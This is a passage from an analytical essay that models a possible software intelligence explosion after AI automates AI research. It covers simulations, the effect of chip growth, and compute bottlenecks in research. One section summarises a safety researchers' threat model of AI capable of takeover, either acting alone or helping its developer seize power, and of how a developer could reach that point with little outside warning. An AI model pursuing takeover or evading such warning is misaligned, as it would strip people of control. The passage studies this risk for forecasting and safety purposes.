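If compute from chips is fixed, the right-hand side is 1, the usual threshold. If it is growing, the right-hand side is the share of growth in effective compute that comes from software. At the start of the example this share is 2.8/3.9, or 0.72, so software progress accelerates if r is above 0.72. As gA rises, the right-hand side approaches 1, so an r below 1 eventually no longer exceeds it. When gA reaches 10, r has to be above 0.90 for software progress to keep accelerating.

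How much chip growth matters therefore depends on how fast software is already improving when full automation arrives. If automation made software progress ten times faster than a tripling each year, gA would start at 11 and progress would accelerate if r > 0.91. Tripling the number of chips every year would then have little effect on whether progress speeds up. Analysts therefore have a good reason to hold compute fixed if they expect a huge initial jump in the speed of software progress, but not if they expect a modest one.

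If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 58% chance of exceeding 1, a 63% chance of exceeding 0.91, and a 73% chance of exceeding 0.72. On this rough estimate, growth in compute raises the chance that software progress accelerates at first from 58% to 73% after a modest jump, or to 63% after a large one. Eth and Davidson's "even more likely" is defensible if a few years of very rapid, accelerating progress count as an intelligence explosion.

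As the critics say, the chance of acceleration that continues without limit is still 58%, because exponential growth in chips does not move the threshold of r = 1. But even if r is below 1 and there is no explosion, progress can still be very fast and accelerate for a time.

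## How much compute growth adds to the speed of progress

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built a simulation for Forethought to estimate how fast AI would improve after full automation. They held the stock of chips fixed, so the results give a baseline for the speed of software progress alone. After a reader complained that the simulation left out chip growth, Davidson estimated how much that growth would add.

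### The simulation

The simulation begins when a developer deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. Before then, software doubles every three months. This doubling time is shorter than the eight or nine months usually quoted for training efficiency, because Davidson and Houlden also count improvements made after training and give extra weight to gains in capability.

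They draw four inputs at random, thousands of times over, from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the speed of software progress at automation | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research (r) at automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Response of the pace to more AI labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

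The estimate of the initial jump is based partly on a survey of five AI researchers. Asked directly, they expected overall AI progress to become about five times faster, which means ten times faster for software if software accounts for half of progress. When they estimated separate sources of speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied that software progress would become 28 times faster. A simple economic model gave a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

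Estimates of the distance to the limits are more speculative. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated systems will take 100 to 1 million times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They add another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, such as better data and faster communication between copies.

In the simulation, each doubling of software subtracts the same amount from r, which reaches zero at the limit. With the median inputs, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a sixth of the journey, when software has improved by a little under two factors of ten. The length of each doubling follows from the previous one:

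next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the exponent is −0.05, so each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before. In a typical run, progress therefore makes a large jump in speed, then accelerates weakly for a short time before slowing down. If r starts at 2.5, software has to double five or six times before the pace of progress doubles.

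### Where the 60% and 20% come from

Davidson and Houlden report a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates from software and chips together, or about a tenfold rise in effective compute. Since software supplied half of that, making three years of progress in one year through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

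These figures are not the odds that progress keeps accelerating, because a single lasting jump in speed could also fit three years of progress into one. If software progress became six times faster at automation and stayed at that speed, that would be enough. The range used for the initial jump already gives a 60% chance of a jump at least that large. The table compares the simulation with this simpler case, which ignores any limits on software.

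| Outcome | Simulation | Initial jump only, no later change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more years of progress within a year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 or more years within a year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 or more years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 or more years within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the runs that speed up happen to offset the runs that slow down almost exactly. The feedback loop is visible in the four-month figures, which could be so high only if progress were accelerating.

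A commenter in the online discussion of the Forethought paper changed the model's assumptions to see what drives its 20% chance of ten years of progress in one year. The chance rose to about 60% with no limit on software, and also to about 60% with the limits in place but r set at 3.6 in every run. When r stayed constant until software hit the limit, the chance was 33%, so the gradual fall in r lowers it from 33% to 20%. Ten years of progress in one year therefore requires both favourable returns and plenty of room for improvement. Davidson agreed, and added that returns could deteriorate well before software came near its limits, in which case even 20% would be too high.

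Another commenter objected that the inputs don't deserve such elaborate treatment. For example, the range for better training data is a factor of 3 to 300, and nothing in the paper rules out 3,000 or 3 million. Davidson conceded that the limits were especially uncertain but maintained that the paper contained real evidence about the size of an explosion. When he raised the upper estimate for improvements on the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed.

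### A version with growing compute

Forethought's paper also includes a "gradual boost" variant, in which compute grows in the background. It begins before full automation, when AI adds only 10% to the speed of software progress. The boost grows over five years to the same final range of 2× to 32×. Over those years compute doubles twelve times, a 4,096-fold increase, then stops growing. Its growth rate is about 5.3× a year, close to the recent growth of training compute but well above the growth of the world's chip stock.

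The paper describes the build-up as exponential in one place and linear in another. In its equations, compute grows exponentially and the boost rises linearly, which is probably what Davidson and Houlden intended.

This variant gives a 59% chance of three years of progress in one year and a 32% chance of ten, compared with 56% and 17% in the matching run without it. The near-doubling of the chance of ten years in one can't be attributed to growing compute alone, because Davidson and Houlden also changed two other inputs. They raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7, because the earlier start made it unnecessary to subtract for improvements made before automation. They also moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. Davidson said in the Forethought discussion that the gradual version produces a slower takeoff if all the parameters are left unchanged.

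The variant is also a poor test of chip growth during an explosion, because its chip growth stops at around the time automation is complete. Davidson suggested working around this by choosing a larger final boost and treating part of it as the effect of later chip growth, but neither set of published results uses this approach.

### How much progress fits into a year

In the same discussion, a reader asked why the main simulation left out compute growth, even though compute would probably grow two- to fourfold each year during the explosion. Davidson replied with two rough estimates.

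His conservative estimate counts only the direct contribution of new chips. If chips have driven half of recent progress and their number keeps growing at the same rate, they add half a year of progress per year, so four years of progress in one year would become four and a half. This is the sum gC = gA + gH, measured in years of progress per year.

The other estimate includes the effect of chips on software research. Under the steady-state formula given earlier, at r = 0.5 each doubling of compute eventually brings one further doubling of software, so the extra progress rises from half a year to a year. For r above 1, he estimated that tripling the number of chips would make progress two to three times faster. He had no simulation of how much extra progress this would add before the slowdown, and guessed that it would again be about a year.

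The reader found this confusing because they expected progress after full automation to be roughly proportional to compute, so that ten times the chips would make everything perhaps eight times faster. By comparison, adding one year of progress to an explosion that already delivers ten seems tiny.

Davidson answered that they agreed about speed. With more chips, ten years of progress could take six months instead of twelve. His smaller figure was for the progress made in a fixed period. Once r drops below 1, progress slows fairly quickly, so the extra chips might raise the twelve-month total only from ten years of progress to eleven.

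Both statements can be true. If the pace doubles throughout, the first year brings the progress that would otherwise have taken two years. The gain over that year is whatever the slower process would have achieved in its second year, which may not be much. In Eth and Davidson's fizzle with r = 0.7, for example, the first five doublings of software take 300 days, and software doubles about 5.5 times in the first year. At twice the pace, the first five doublings take only 150 days, but software doubles about 7.5 times in the year, which is 36% more.

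Davidson's estimate of an extra year therefore depends on the explosion slowing within about a year. If software progress were still accelerating after twelve months, the second year would bring more progress than the first, and doubling the pace would add far more than he suggests.

The simpler case in the table above, where software keeps its initial speed, gives a rough idea of how his estimates would change the 60% and 20%. If chips supply half a year of progress, software needs to supply only two and a half of the three years, and the chance of success rises from 60% to 67%. If they supply a whole year, it rises to 75%. The chance of ten years of progress in one rises from 17% to 19% in the first case and 21% in the second. Compute growth therefore helps considerably with the lower bar but only slightly with the higher one. This calculation leaves out any acceleration the chips might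 cause, so it suits the typical run better than the extreme ones.

The reader's eightfold speedup is twice what Forethought's equations give with the median inputs. In those equations, ten times as many chips for experiments would double the pace of software research, and the pace would quadruple if the extra chips also ran ten times as many automated researchers. Training may explain part of the gap, since a developer with more chips can train smarter automated researchers as well as run more of them.

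### Explosions that last months and explosions that last years

Chips take time to accumulate, whichever of these figures is right. A stock that triples every year grows only 1.3-fold in three months. If an explosion is over by then, the developer will have had roughly the same number of chips for most of it as at the start.

The basic research equation makes this precise. With R = A × H, it becomes:

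dA/dt = δ × H^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The number of chips multiplies the pace of software progress by H^λ at every level of software. Software therefore passes through the same levels on a growing stock as on a fixed one, only sooner. Suppose that software would take T years to reach some milestone on the chips available at the start. If the stock grows at the rate gH, it takes:

t = ln(1 + λ × gH × T) / (λ × gH)

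This works for any milestone and any r, including an r that falls as software improves, as long as λ stays the same. The next table assumes that λ = 0.6, the value in Forethought's median case, and that chips triple every year.

| Time to the milestone on fixed chips | Time with chips tripling yearly | Time saved | Growth in chips by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.8 months | 7% | 1.3× |
| 6 months | 5.2 months | 14% | 1.6× |
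| 1 year | 9.2 months | 23% | 2.3× |
| 2 years | 1.3 years | 36% | 4× |
| 5 years | 2.2 years | 56% | 11× |
| 10 years | 3.1 years | 69% | 29× |
| 20 years | 4.0 years | 80% | 83× |

Chip growth saves about a week in an explosion that would otherwise last three months, and almost seven years in one that would otherwise last ten. Slightly slower chip growth changes this only slightly. If chips grew 2.6× a year instead of tripling, the ten-year explosion would take 3.3 years instead of 3.1.

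Forecasters can reasonably ignore new chips if they expect a software-driven intelligence explosion to finish within a few months, but if they expect a gradual process, holding compute fixed will make their dates badly wrong. For example, a forecast of ten years on fixed chips means about three years with ordinary chip growth, so taking the ten-year figure at face value could lead to complacency.

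The modelled length of an explosion also depends on how capable the AI is when the simulation starts. In a footnote to the Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden explain why they start with AI equivalent to 900 times as much research labour. If they had started at only ten times, their model would have shown a slow explosion over several years, but it would have missed the effect of rising compute, which would make the real process accelerate much more quickly. If they had started at 100,000 times, much of the explosion would already have happened. The 900-fold figure is a compromise that leaves out the slow early period, when compute matters most.

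METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a deliberately conservative model with eight parameters, in which compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. In the median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most runs, AI efficiency rises 1,000- to 10,000,000-fold by 2035, and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold. These results don't require AI to automate all coding or to develop superhuman judgement about which research to pursue. From 2026 to 2035, though, even a chip stock growing 2.6× a year would become more than 5,000 times larger, so the results can't be assumed to hold if the stock stayed at its 2026 level.

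### The number of chips when automation arrives

The times in the table are relative to the chips that exist at the start, so a developer that begins with more chips goes through the whole process faster. In the basic model, the time to reach a given level of software is proportional to H^(−λ). With λ at 0.6, ten times the chips cut that time to a quarter, and a hundred times the chips to about a sixteenth. The threshold for acceleration stays at r = 1 because the factor H^λ is the same throughout the process.

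Forethought's definition of automation also assumes a starting level of compute. Davidson and Houlden get roughly 900 times the labour by assuming a company has enough chips to run the equivalent of a million human researchers, compared with about a thousand human employees. With a tenth of the chips, the company could run the equivalent of 100,000. If each copy still thought 30 times as fast as a human, there would be about three copies per employee instead of 30. In their simple economic model, the initial speed-up would then be about 8× instead of 15×, before accounting for having fewer chips for experiments.

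If chips triple every year, a developer that automates its research two years later does so with nine times as many chips, and software would then pass through the same levels almost four times as fast. A delay in automation would therefore give people more time to prepare before the explosion but less during it. A delay could also lower r, as Eth and Davidson argue, which would make the process slow down sooner. The basic model can't determine which effect would be larger.

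Chip growth also matters less when the developer starts with a large stock of chips. If a milestone is five years away on a fixed stock, growth cuts the wait by 56%, to 2.2 years. With ten times as many chips at the start, the milestone is 15 months away on a fixed stock, and growth cuts the wait by 27%, to 11 months. Much of compute's contribution to a fast explosion would come from chips the developer had bought years earlier.

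### Whether there is a critical level

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, disagrees. He thinks self-improvement would fizzle out unless compute was both above a critical level and still rising. The basic model treats these two conditions differently.

The equation has no critical level of compute. A developer with a thousandth of its rival's chips would follow the same path, about 63 times more slowly if λ is 0.6. If r is above 1 for one developer at a given level of software, it is above 1 for both. But this result comes from the form of the equation, in which one chip is a scaled-down version of a million chips. Real research may not scale this way, since some algorithms may prove better only at a scale that a small developer can't reach. Forethought mentions a similar possibility, that returns might deteriorate far from the limits because further improvements "require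 massive computational experiments that are not available". In that case r would depend on the number of chips, and self-improvement could stall below some level of compute.

Brundage's other condition, that compute must keep rising, holds in the basic model if r is below 1 but not if r is above 1, at least until software gets close enough to its limits for r to fall. His view therefore depends on r being low, or on r being low whenever the stock of chips stops growing. The second possibility is harder to rule out, because researchers have never worked for long with a stock that wasn't growing.

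### What developers could build without many more chip factories

The dispute about r and definitions may distract from a more practical question. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, propose asking whether a leading developer could build AI capable of taking over *before* it has used AI to expand chip production to more than ten times above the existing trend. That trend already includes rising spending on chips and improvements in what each dollar buys, so ordinary exponential growth doesn't count toward the tenfold increase.

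Their broad definition of takeover includes AI systems acting alone, helping their developers seize power, or siding with an adversary of the United States. AI counts as capable of takeover if an attempt would have more than a 25% chance of success in a world where nobody else had powerful AI, and if no plausible action by human institutions could prevent it. They note that a system could fail this test just because its owner lacked the chips to run enough copies, so the level of compute matters here too.

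A tenfold expansion of chip production would be hard to hide and slow to carry out. A company would have to sell its AI's labour to firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and wait for new fabrication plants. People would notice that AI was transforming the economy. ASML and the Dutch government would gain some influence over what happened next and might use it to demand precautions. If a developer could reach the same capabilities without this expansion, the dangerous period could begin with far less warning.

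An SIE is one way to reach the goal, but there are others. Full automation might give software progress a single large boost, with no acceleration afterwards, and that might be enough. A developer might buy up the chips that existing factories can make, including those that now make phone chips. A new algorithm might start a period of rapid gains. Or the leader might have no close competitors, and so be able to go more slowly. But an SIE might also happen and still be too slow to reach the goal before a rival expanded its chip production.

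Greenblatt estimates about a 75% chance that this is feasible, assuming AI systems outperform the best human experts before 2040. He puts the chance of it happening at about 60%, because expanding chip production is difficult and a developer with a quicker route would probably take it. He says both estimates are liable to change. He is also unsure whether ten is the right multiple, because a threefold expansion might be enough to alert the world.

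One commenter thought these probabilities were too high. Historically, chips, spending and algorithms have grown together, and algorithms have always improved faster than the industry could expand chip production. The commenter saw no reason why algorithms should suddenly pull far ahead of the other two when AI becomes capable of a takeover. Greenblatt replied that automation changes the relationship because better algorithms would then directly increase the supply of research labour. Even so, he gave only about a 50% chance that software alone could sustain accelerating growth long enough to put effective compute 500-fold ahead of the trend. His 75% estimate is higher because it includes the routes that don't require r to exceed 1.

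## When experiments are limited by chips

An automated researcher with an idea for a better training method still has to test it on chips that could otherwise run more researchers. The formula R = A × H leaves this out. Sceptics of an SIE object that better software would multiply the researchers but not the chips they need for experiments.

### Two inputs instead of one

To model the objection, split research input into cognitive labour, L, and experiment compute, E, each measured relative to its level today. Economists often combine two inputs with a function whose elasticity of substitution is constant, which they call a CES function:

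R = [γ × L^ρ + (1 − γ) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters compared with experiments. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = L^γ × E^(1−γ). More labour then always helps, but doubling it multiplies research input by only 2^γ. If ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so the scarcer one limits how high research input can go. As σ approaches 0, research input approaches the smaller of the two.

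The rest of the research equation stays the same. After full automation, better software raises L while E stays where it is. The conditions for an explosion on fixed chips, which Whitfill and Wu derive in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, become in this notation:

| Labour and experiments are | σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | above 1 | r > 1 |
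| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | r × γ > 1 |
| Complements | below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers set off an explosion without help from AI.

### The Cobb-Douglas condition

The middle row assumes a fixed number of chips, so L is proportional to A and research input is proportional to A^γ. Substituting this into the research equation makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λγ − β). Growth therefore speeds up if λγ exceeds β, and dividing by β gives r × γ > 1. This means r has to be above 1.43 if γ is 0.7, and above 2 if γ is 0.5.

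Researchers usually estimate γ from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's effect on research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets γ at 0.7 because labour accounts for about 70% of research and development spending in US data. That figure covers technology in general, and AI companies spend much more on chips. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Those amounts would put γ at 0.41 and the threshold for r at 2.4.

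Spending could be a misleading measure of how much researchers and chips each contribute if companies can't hire the researchers they want. One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling the researchers at Anthropic would raise output by 50%, and doubling the chips by only 18%. Those numbers imply a γ of 0.71, so the threshold might be 1.4 after all.

Some published values of r already include γ. Forethought's simulation has a λ of 0.6 but assumes that the pace of progress responds to AI labour with an exponent of only 0.3, which amounts to a γ of 0.5. Its median r of 1.2 is therefore what this section calls r × γ, and r alone would be 2.4. Comparing 1.2 with 1 is correct, but multiplying 1.2 by γ would count the shortage of experiments twice. Eth and Davidson reduce r from 1–4 to 0.5–2, which is the same reduction that a γ of 0.5 would produce.

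The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on don't include this correction. The central estimates for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals that together span 0.38 to 3.21. If they reflect growth in experiment compute as well as in labour, the correction lowers the central estimates to between 0.84 and 1.33 with a weight of 0.7, and to between 0.6 and 0.95 with a weight of 0.5. They can therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on which plausible weight is used.

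### A thirtyfold ceiling

Tom Davidson works through the case of complements in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note with almost the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper. He gives labour and experiments equal weight, sets ρ at −0.2, and holds E at 1. When labour is unlimited, L^ρ goes to zero because ρ is negative, and only the experiment term remains:

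R = (1 − γ)^(1/ρ) × E = 0.5^(−5) = 32

An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers starting work today would therefore make software improve only about 30 times faster. The next table shows how the pace approaches its limit for several values of ρ.

| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 100,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
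| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | 316× | no ceiling |

Davidson wrote the note partly in reply to researchers at Epoch AI, who had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research had the same elasticity, progress could never become more than about six times faster. Other estimates from the wider economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which Forethought translates into maximum speed-ups of between 2 and 100 times.

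The ceiling is very sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. At ρ = −0.2, a γ of 0.7 raises the ceiling from 32 to about 410, while the γ of 0.41 implied by OpenAI's reported spending lowers it to about 14. Davidson also treats R as the pace of progress, which assumes λ is 1. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research input makes progress only eight times faster.

Acceleration can end early even when the ceiling on speed is high. Let s be the percentage rise in research input from 1% more labour. In the Cobb-Douglas case s always equals γ, but when labour and chips are complements, s shrinks as labour grows. At ρ = −0.2, it falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when labour grows a thousandfold. The general condition for acceleration on fixed chips is r × s > 1, so r would have to exceed 2 at the start and 5 after that growth in labour.

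### Letting the experiments grow

Now suppose that the chips for researchers and the chips for experiments both grow at the rate gH. Labour then grows at gA + gH and experiment compute at gH, which makes research input grow at s × gA + gH. The growth rate of software changes according to:

d(ln gA)/dt = (λ × s − β) × gA + λ × gH

When researchers and experiments are complements, s shrinks towards zero because software adds researchers faster than the company adds experiments. Software growth then settles at gA = r × gH, so steady chip growth produces steady software progress. The ceiling on research input rises in proportion to the number of chips, from 32 to 96 when they triple, but by then software is also harder to improve.

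In the Cobb-Douglas case with r × γ below 1, software growth settles at a higher rate, r/(1 − r × γ) × gH. The table below uses r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5), as in the earlier example. Research in that example needed only labour, and software reached infinity within four years with or without new chips. "Experiments only" is the case where labour and experiments are complements and labour is already so plentiful that only experiments limit the speed of research.

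| Research input | Chips | gA at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, γ = 0.5 | fixed | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | falls towards zero |
| Cobb-Douglas, γ = 0.5 | tripling yearly | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | levels off at 3.3 |
| Experiments only | fixed | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | falls towards zero |
| Experiments only | tripling yearly | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | levels off at 1.3 |

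In the last two rows, the same r that produced a singularity with labour alone produces a slowdown. When software progress depends only on experiments, chip growth keeps software doubling about every six months instead of stalling, but it doesn't produce an explosion. Brundage's condition that compute must keep rising then holds for any r, as long as ideas get harder to find.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, chip growth can also turn an early slowdown into an early acceleration, as in the second row. At any given moment, gA is rising if r > gA/(γ × gA + gH). At the start of the example, this threshold is 1.12, compared with 2 when chips are fixed. Chip growth lowers the threshold more here than in the one-input model because the software feedback is weaker and progress depends more on chips.

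This changes the earlier rough odds based on Forethought's range. Because that range already includes a γ of 0.5, the chance that software progress accelerates at first is now 85% rather than 73% after a modest jump in speed, and 67% rather than 63% after a large one. The chance on fixed chips and the chance of acceleration without limit are both still 58%, which is too high if the inputs are complements.

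### Four laboratories, two answers

The elasticities in this debate came from factories until Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that every company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the amount of research it wanted, and that AI did none of the cognitive labour before 2025. The CES function then implies:

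ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If the company keeps compute per employee the same, σ is 0.

Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements for the years they cover, and otherwise from job postings, news reports and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental rate of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for their speed.

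Research compute is the weakest data series. Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind each company's notable models and assumed that every company used a third as much for research each year. That ratio comes from a single report about OpenAI in 2024.

The first specification uses research compute as the second input. The other uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, on the theory that small experiments are a poor guide to what works at the frontier. This version adds training compute to the regression as a control.

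| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Labour and compute are strong substitutes under the first specification and close to perfect complements under the second. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

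The answers differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew so quickly. Companies spent a larger share of their money on compute as its price fell, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. They also spent a larger share on frontier experiments despite the rising cost, which suggests that researchers' labor couldn't replace those experiments.

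Whitfill and Wu say that their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results. The 0.89 in the last row is an exception because it makes labour and raw compute complements. With equal weights it would imply a ceiling of roughly 300-fold, but its standard error is 0.10, so it is also compatible with Cobb-Douglas.

They give one reason to distrust the first specification. If raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of frontier models shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely. The second regression, however, is less persuasive than its fit suggests. It accounts for 98% of the variation partly because research compute is defined as a third of training compute, so the same series appears on both sides of the equation.

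The assumption that research used a third as much compute as final training may also be far off. The later estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments implies that research used nine times as much. An error that was the same in every year would affect only the constant in the regression, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be "badly wrong" because it in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

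### How larger models use up the new chips

The second specification has a consequence that matters more for compute growth than the value of σ. Its experiment input is:

E = x × research compute / frontier training compute

Here x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If they can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the frontier model, x is 1,000.

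Suppose a company has 300 units of research compute and its largest model takes 100 units to train, so it can run three full-scale experiments. If it triples its chips and trains a model three times as large, it has 900 units for research, but it can still run only three full-scale experiments because each now takes 300. Better software doesn't help either, since it raises the effective compute of the experiments and of the frontier model in the same proportion.

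In this version, the long-run growth rate of software is r times that of E, the number of frontier experiments, rather than that of chips. E grows only if research compute grows faster than the compute used to train frontier models. Recently, frontier training compute has grown 5× a year, while the world's chip stock has grown about 3.3×. If research compute had grown at the same rate as the chip stock, E would have fallen by about a third each year. Software progress could then stall even if the number of chips grew exponentially, though the larger models would still add to effective compute.

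A company could avoid this by holding its frontier model at a fixed size, at least for a while, and using all its new chips for research. It could also raise x. Whitfill and Wu show that the level of x doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion as long as x stays constant, but AI systems might keep getting better at extrapolating, which would keep raising x.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts, suggests a related way around the shortage of chips. Better judgement about which experiments to run would yield more progress from each unit of experiment compute. By its calculation, progress in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself if the return to researcher quality exceeded about 0.21, for almost any division of spending between experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues infer 0.15 to 0.3 for what appears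 to be the same parameter, so the condition may or may not be met. The calculation also assumes that judgement improves as quickly in real frontier research as on the test.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson thinks experiments would limit an SIE mostly in its late stages. His weaker arguments concern the elasticities, which are taken from studies of labour and capital. In the typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an SIE would raise labour by many factors of ten. Studies over longer periods also find higher values of ρ, perhaps because firms need time to redesign production around a newly abundant input. Fast-thinking AI systems might make such changes in days or weeks.

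The economic estimates also count workers without accounting for how good they are. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their guess supports placing a high value on better labour within the human range, though no company has ever had such a workforce.

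A more serious argument is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then rise with A, so research input is again proportional to A × H, whatever the value of σ, and the threshold returns to r > 1. This requires efficiency to improve equally for running researchers and for running experiments. If one improves more slowly and the inputs are complements, the slower one limits the growth of research input.

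Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, which would remove the gain. Davidson replies that, if so, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over that period, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ of zero with experiments as the scarce input. It is weaker evidence against milder complements, since companies were also hiring quickly and the extra researchers could have partly offset the fall in experiments.

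He also thinks the implied ceilings are implausibly low. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and optimise every part of the software, which has no close parallel in a washing-machine factory. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

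His last argument is that AI can improve by several routes, including better data and better tools around a finished model, and that it is enough for one of them to work without large experiments. Past experience gives this argument limited support, since a review described in Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

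Davidson puts the chance of an SIE despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines an SIE here as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. Like the 60% and 20% from Forethought's simulation, his estimate is about the speed of progress, not its acceleration.

The distinction matters for his claim that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But when labour has grown only 1,000-fold, the pace is already 10 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. If the number of chips stayed fixed, acceleration would end even sooner. With Forethought's median returns, an r of 2.4 with equal weights, r × s drops below 1 once labour has grown about fivefold at ρ = −0.2, or about 29-fold at ρ = −0.1. The 900-fold jump in labour at the start of Forethought's simulation would pass both points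 at once. Progress could still be very fast, but it would slow from the first day unless more chips arrived or experiments needed less compute.

### Whether labour and compute limit progress in the same way

A commenter on Davidson's note objected to the CES function. The function is symmetric, so if compute and labour are poor substitutes, a shortage of either limits progress. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight factors of ten, and the number of researchers by only three or four factors of ten. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. Instead, that share grew.

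The commenter suggested an asymmetric alternative in which more compute always speeds up progress, while more labour multiplies the pace only up to a maximum that hardly depends on the amount of compute. A company with few researchers and many chips could keep improving by running larger experiments, but a company with unlimited researchers and few chips could not.

In this model, if the number of chips is fixed, automation speeds up progress once, and then progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If the number of chips grows, progress continues at a rate set by that growth. The long-run result is the same as with complements, but this model can also explain why companies kept buying chips.

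The commenter doubted that the maximum is low. A company whose employees thought ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher was as good as OpenAI's median one, would presumably make progress about ten times more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if labour stopped helping at exactly the level today's companies have reached, so employees who thought ten times faster should bring a comparable gain.

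Davidson accepted the historical argument against the simple CES model but thought it had less force against the version with frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments hasn't grown by many factors of ten. Companies now pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers ask for more compute, so neither researchers nor compute seems to be a hard bottleneck yet. This is weak evidence about what would happen with a workforce thousands of times larger.

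The question was still open in September 2026. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 estimates as inconclusive. They propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

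## Limits on how much compute research can use at once

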